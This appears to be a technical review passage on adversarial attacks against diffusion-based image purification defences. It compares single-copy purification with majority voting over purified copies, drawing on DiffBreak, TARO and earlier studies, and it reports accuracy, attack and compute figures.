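Independent random clean-ups help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If the system classifies one copy per submission and the attack succeeds with probability $q$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $n$ submissions is $1-(1-q)^n$. The table compares this with a majority vote over 11 copies, assuming two classes.

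| $q$ | One copy, one submission | One copy, ten submissions | Vote of 11, one submission | Vote of 11, ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 99% | 25% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 60% | over 99.9% | 75% | over 99.9% |

At $q = 0.1$, voting turns a system that an attacker will probably beat within ten tries into one that almost never fails. At $q = 0.4$, the vote is usually right, but ten tries are still enough to beat it. Raising the number of copies to 101 lowers the failure rate to about 2% per submission and about 20% over ten submissions. At $q = 0.6$, adding copies makes the vote more likely to fail.

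With two classes and a very large number of copies, the vote is right on exactly those images where $q$, the chance of misclassifying a single copy, is below one half. Accuracy from a single copy is one minus the average of $q$. If half of the images have $q = 0.1$ and the other half have $q = 0.9$, both methods are right 50% of the time, so voting makes the answers repeatable but not more accurate.

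A defender could keep attackers from gaining anything by resubmitting an image if it used the same noise every time. But much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing the noise. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Wei measured a robust accuracy of 71.9% under a standard attack when the noise was fresh, and 23.7% when it was fixed and the attacker knew it.

When attackers cannot predict the noise, they average over many draws of it, which lowered the 71.9% to 59.3%. Liu and Wei point out that such an attack is designed against the average of all possible copies but tested on a single one. Voting over many copies removes much of this mismatch. Voting therefore reduces bad luck for both attacker and defender, and which of them gains more has to be measured.

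### Averaging over purified copies before 2025

Researchers averaged over purified copies before diffusion models became the usual purifier. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used an energy-based model, a network that assigns low energy to realistic images, and moved the incoming image towards lower energy in 1,500 small random steps. They did this in parallel for $H$ copies and averaged the logits. If $T(x)$ is a randomly purified version of $x$ and $f$ the classifier, the average approximates

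$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

which no longer depends on chance. Their reason for averaging was partly about fair testing: with few copies, a system that is right on average may still get an image wrong by bad luck, and a tester would record a successful attack. Many images changed label from run to run with about 10 copies but were consistently right with about 150.

On CIFAR-10, Hill and colleagues reported 84.1% clean accuracy and 54.9% robust accuracy against an attack that accounted for the averaging and stayed within the 8/255 limit. They averaged logits but noted that probabilities would also work. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) used probabilities in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. Their system adds noise to the image, removes it in a few steps, and repeats this several times. It then combines the softmax probabilities from the resulting copies,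 which limits the influence of any one badly purified copy.

These results are outdated, and the robust accuracies were probably too high. Calculating the gradient through many purification steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. With a more accurate calculation, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 33.5% instead of 66.9% for the method by Yoon and colleagues, and 46.8% instead of 74.4% for DiffPure. Hill and colleagues also used an approximation to get their 54.9%.

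Lee and Kim also compared running purification in parallel with running it in sequence. Combining several parallel runs raised clean accuracy, by 8.17 points with 40 runs at a high noise level, but left robust accuracy about the same. Purifying one image several times in a row raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Their own defence combined ten parallel runs, each with eight purifications in sequence. Its robust accuracy was 55.8%, nine points above DiffPure's but about ten below that of an adversarially trained network of the same design.

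### The case against testing one purification

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; NeurIPS 2025; revised February 2026) is the most detailed study of voting. Most earlier tests purified the final attacked image once and checked the label. Kassis and colleagues reject this method because one draw is a poor estimate of the image's $q$. If $q = 0.4$, the defence passes such a test more often than not, yet an attacker can beat it by sending the image again. A login system may block a user after ten failures, but a spam or phishing filter often keeps no record of earlier attempts.

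Kassis and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation of why purification works, which is that the diffusion model only produces natural-looking images, so an attack cannot survive it. The model that removes the noise is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. They prove that an attack which follows the whole calculation, from the original image through every purification step to the label, in effect steers the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but not how high $q$ can go, which has to be measured in experiments.

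Before running these, they corrected several errors in earlier attack software. One was a rounding mismatch between the time steps used to purify an image and those used to calculate the attack. At DiffPure's usual setting, this made the calculated direction almost useless. With the corrections, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.1% when they purified the final image once, compared with 70.6% in the original DiffPure paper. It was 30.9% when they purified the final image 20 times and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. The attack settings differed somewhat between the two tests, so the number of purifications may not explain the whole drop.

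Kassis and colleagues propose taking a majority vote over several purified copies instead of purifying the image once. They use 10 copies for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They tested the vote on 256 images per dataset against an attacker who knew the whole system and whose changes to the image were limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The purifiers were DiffPure and GDMP; GDMP also uses the incoming image to guide noise removal. In the worst-case column, the defence succeeds only if every copy is classified correctly. All accuracies are percentages.

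| Dataset, purifier and classifier | Copies | Clean, one copy | Clean, vote | Attacked, worst case | Attacked, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| same | 10 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 17.2 | 39.5 |
| same | 128 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 17.6 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| same | 10 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 7.0 | 16.8 |
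| same | 128 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 5.5 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 8 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 12.1 | 29.7 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 8 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 21.1 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 8 | 69.1 | 75.0 | 20.7 | 32.8 |

The gap between the last two columns overstates the benefit of voting, because the attacker gets several tries in the worst-case column, while the vote column combines those tries into one decision. It is fairer to compare the vote with the rows for one copy. For DiffPure, ten copies raised robust accuracy by 4.3 points, or eleven images out of 256, and 128 copies raised it by 12.6 points. For GDMP, the gains were 8.2 and 24.2 points. The attack on 128 copies averaged over more noise, which made it stronger, so a weak attack does not explain the improvement.

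Lee and Kim had found no such gain in robust accuracy, probably because of a difference in how successes are counted. Kassis and colleagues check the label after each of up to 100 rounds of the attack and stop at the first error, so an attacker facing a system with one copy has many chances to get lucky. Voting removes most of that luck. If Lee and Kim checked only the final image, luck would have affected their single-run figures less, and voting would have had less of it to remove.

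Even with 128 copies, DiffPure was right on fewer than half of the attacked images. The most robust single network in Bunzel's comparison does much better under the same limit, without purification. Newer purifiers did no better than DiffPure in this test. One of them, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The MimicDiffusion paper reported a robust accuracy of 92.7%, but earlier attack software could not follow the guidance. After Kassis and colleagues fixed this, a vote over 128 copies was right on 25.8% of images.

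### Smooth changes survive in every copy

Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways. Random noise hides such changes well, and a given change may affect the label on only some of the copies. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that smooth changes, in which neighbouring pixels shift together over large areas, would survive the noise in nearly all the copies. They adapted a method developed for removing watermarks from images and designed the changes to defeat the vote.

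The vote then failed almost completely. With 128 copies on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 2.7% and 3.1% for DiffPure with two different classifiers, and 0% and 0.4% for GDMP. With 8 copies on ImageNet, it was 0% in four of six tests and 0.4% (a single image) in the other two. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did no better, at 0.8%. In the simple model, this means the attack had raised $q$ above one half on nearly every image.

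These figures are not directly comparable with the 47.7% under the 8/255 limit, because the smooth attack had no per-pixel limit. Instead, it had to stay below a threshold on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Some of the drop may therefore come from larger changes rather than from their smoothness. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold from earlier work and published sample images, but did not run their own viewer study. If the altered images do look normal, the difference in limits matters little to a defender, since a real attacker has no reason to respect a per-pixel limit.

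### A purifier that merges images instead of labels

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) confirm the result for standard purifiers and report a much better one for their own. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure and a simpler one-step purifier both had 0.0% robust accuracy under the smooth attack. TARO had 90.1%, and AAOpt, an earlier method by the same researchers, had 85.4%.

TARO does not noise the image once and then clean it up. It adjusts the image gradually, in 20 steps for this test. At each step, the diffusion model makes two estimates of the clean image, a coarse one $u_c$ from a heavily noised version and a fine one $u_f$ from a lightly noised version. The coarse estimate contains less of the attack but also less detail. TARO combines them as

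$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and moves the image towards the result. With $\gamma = 1.1$, the value in this test, the target lies slightly beyond the fine estimate. The version that faced the smooth attack, TARO-2-AA, also uses a second model trained on the alterations that attacks typically leave behind, so it depends on having seen attacks in advance.

This method fuses the images before classification, and Wesego and Rooshenas describe no vote. Their main tests use 20 random samples for the defence, but they don't state how they combine them, so the 90.1% is not evidence for any particular fusion rule. It suggests that a purifier that keeps $q$ low matters more than how the system counts its copies.

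The number itself warrants caution. The test used 64 images and averaged the results over three trials, so one image is worth 1.6 points in each trial. In another test, TARO-2-AA correctly labelled 94.7% of images carrying smooth changes designed against DiffPure, slightly above its usual accuracy on clean images.

The larger uncertainty is whether the attack was strong enough. When Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested CLIPure, another purifier that adjusts the image in steps, with an attack that followed every step, its robust accuracy fell from a reported 91.1% to 0.0%. Their main tests of TARO used an approximation that did not follow every step. Under a different attack that followed every step, tested on 128 images, the version without the second model fell from about 88% to 71.1%, while TARO-2-AA still reached 87.5%. They do not specify which kind of calculation they used for the smooth attack.

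### What each decision costs

Purification takes far longer than classification, and purifying several copies for a vote takes longer still. Kassis and colleagues timed it on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. Purifying one copy of a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds, 10 copies took 6.5 seconds and 128 copies took 26.5 seconds. For an ImageNet image, one copy took about 7 seconds and 8 copies took about 25. The processor's memory can hold at most 128 CIFAR-10 copies or 8 ImageNet copies at once.

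At full load, a vote of ten copies takes about ten times as much processor time as a single purification. Processing 128 copies takes 26.5 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds per copy, so ten copies take about 2 seconds per decision. In these figures, ten copies of one small image take almost no longer than one because a single image leaves most of the processor idle, but a busy service would use that capacity for other users' images.

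Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO-2-AA takes 1.45 seconds for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, also on an A100, but with only 5 steps. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, the 20 steps of the smooth-attack test would take about 5.8 seconds per batch, and a decision based on 20 samples per image would take about 0.9 seconds. That would make TARO faster than a vote of ten DiffPure copies. Hill and colleagues' older method needed far more steps, with 150 copies at 1,500 steps each, or 225,000 steps per decision, though each step used a small network.

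Kassis and colleagues recommend 10 copies for ordinary use on CIFAR-10, and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed. They found that adding copies beyond about 128 hardly improved robust accuracy.
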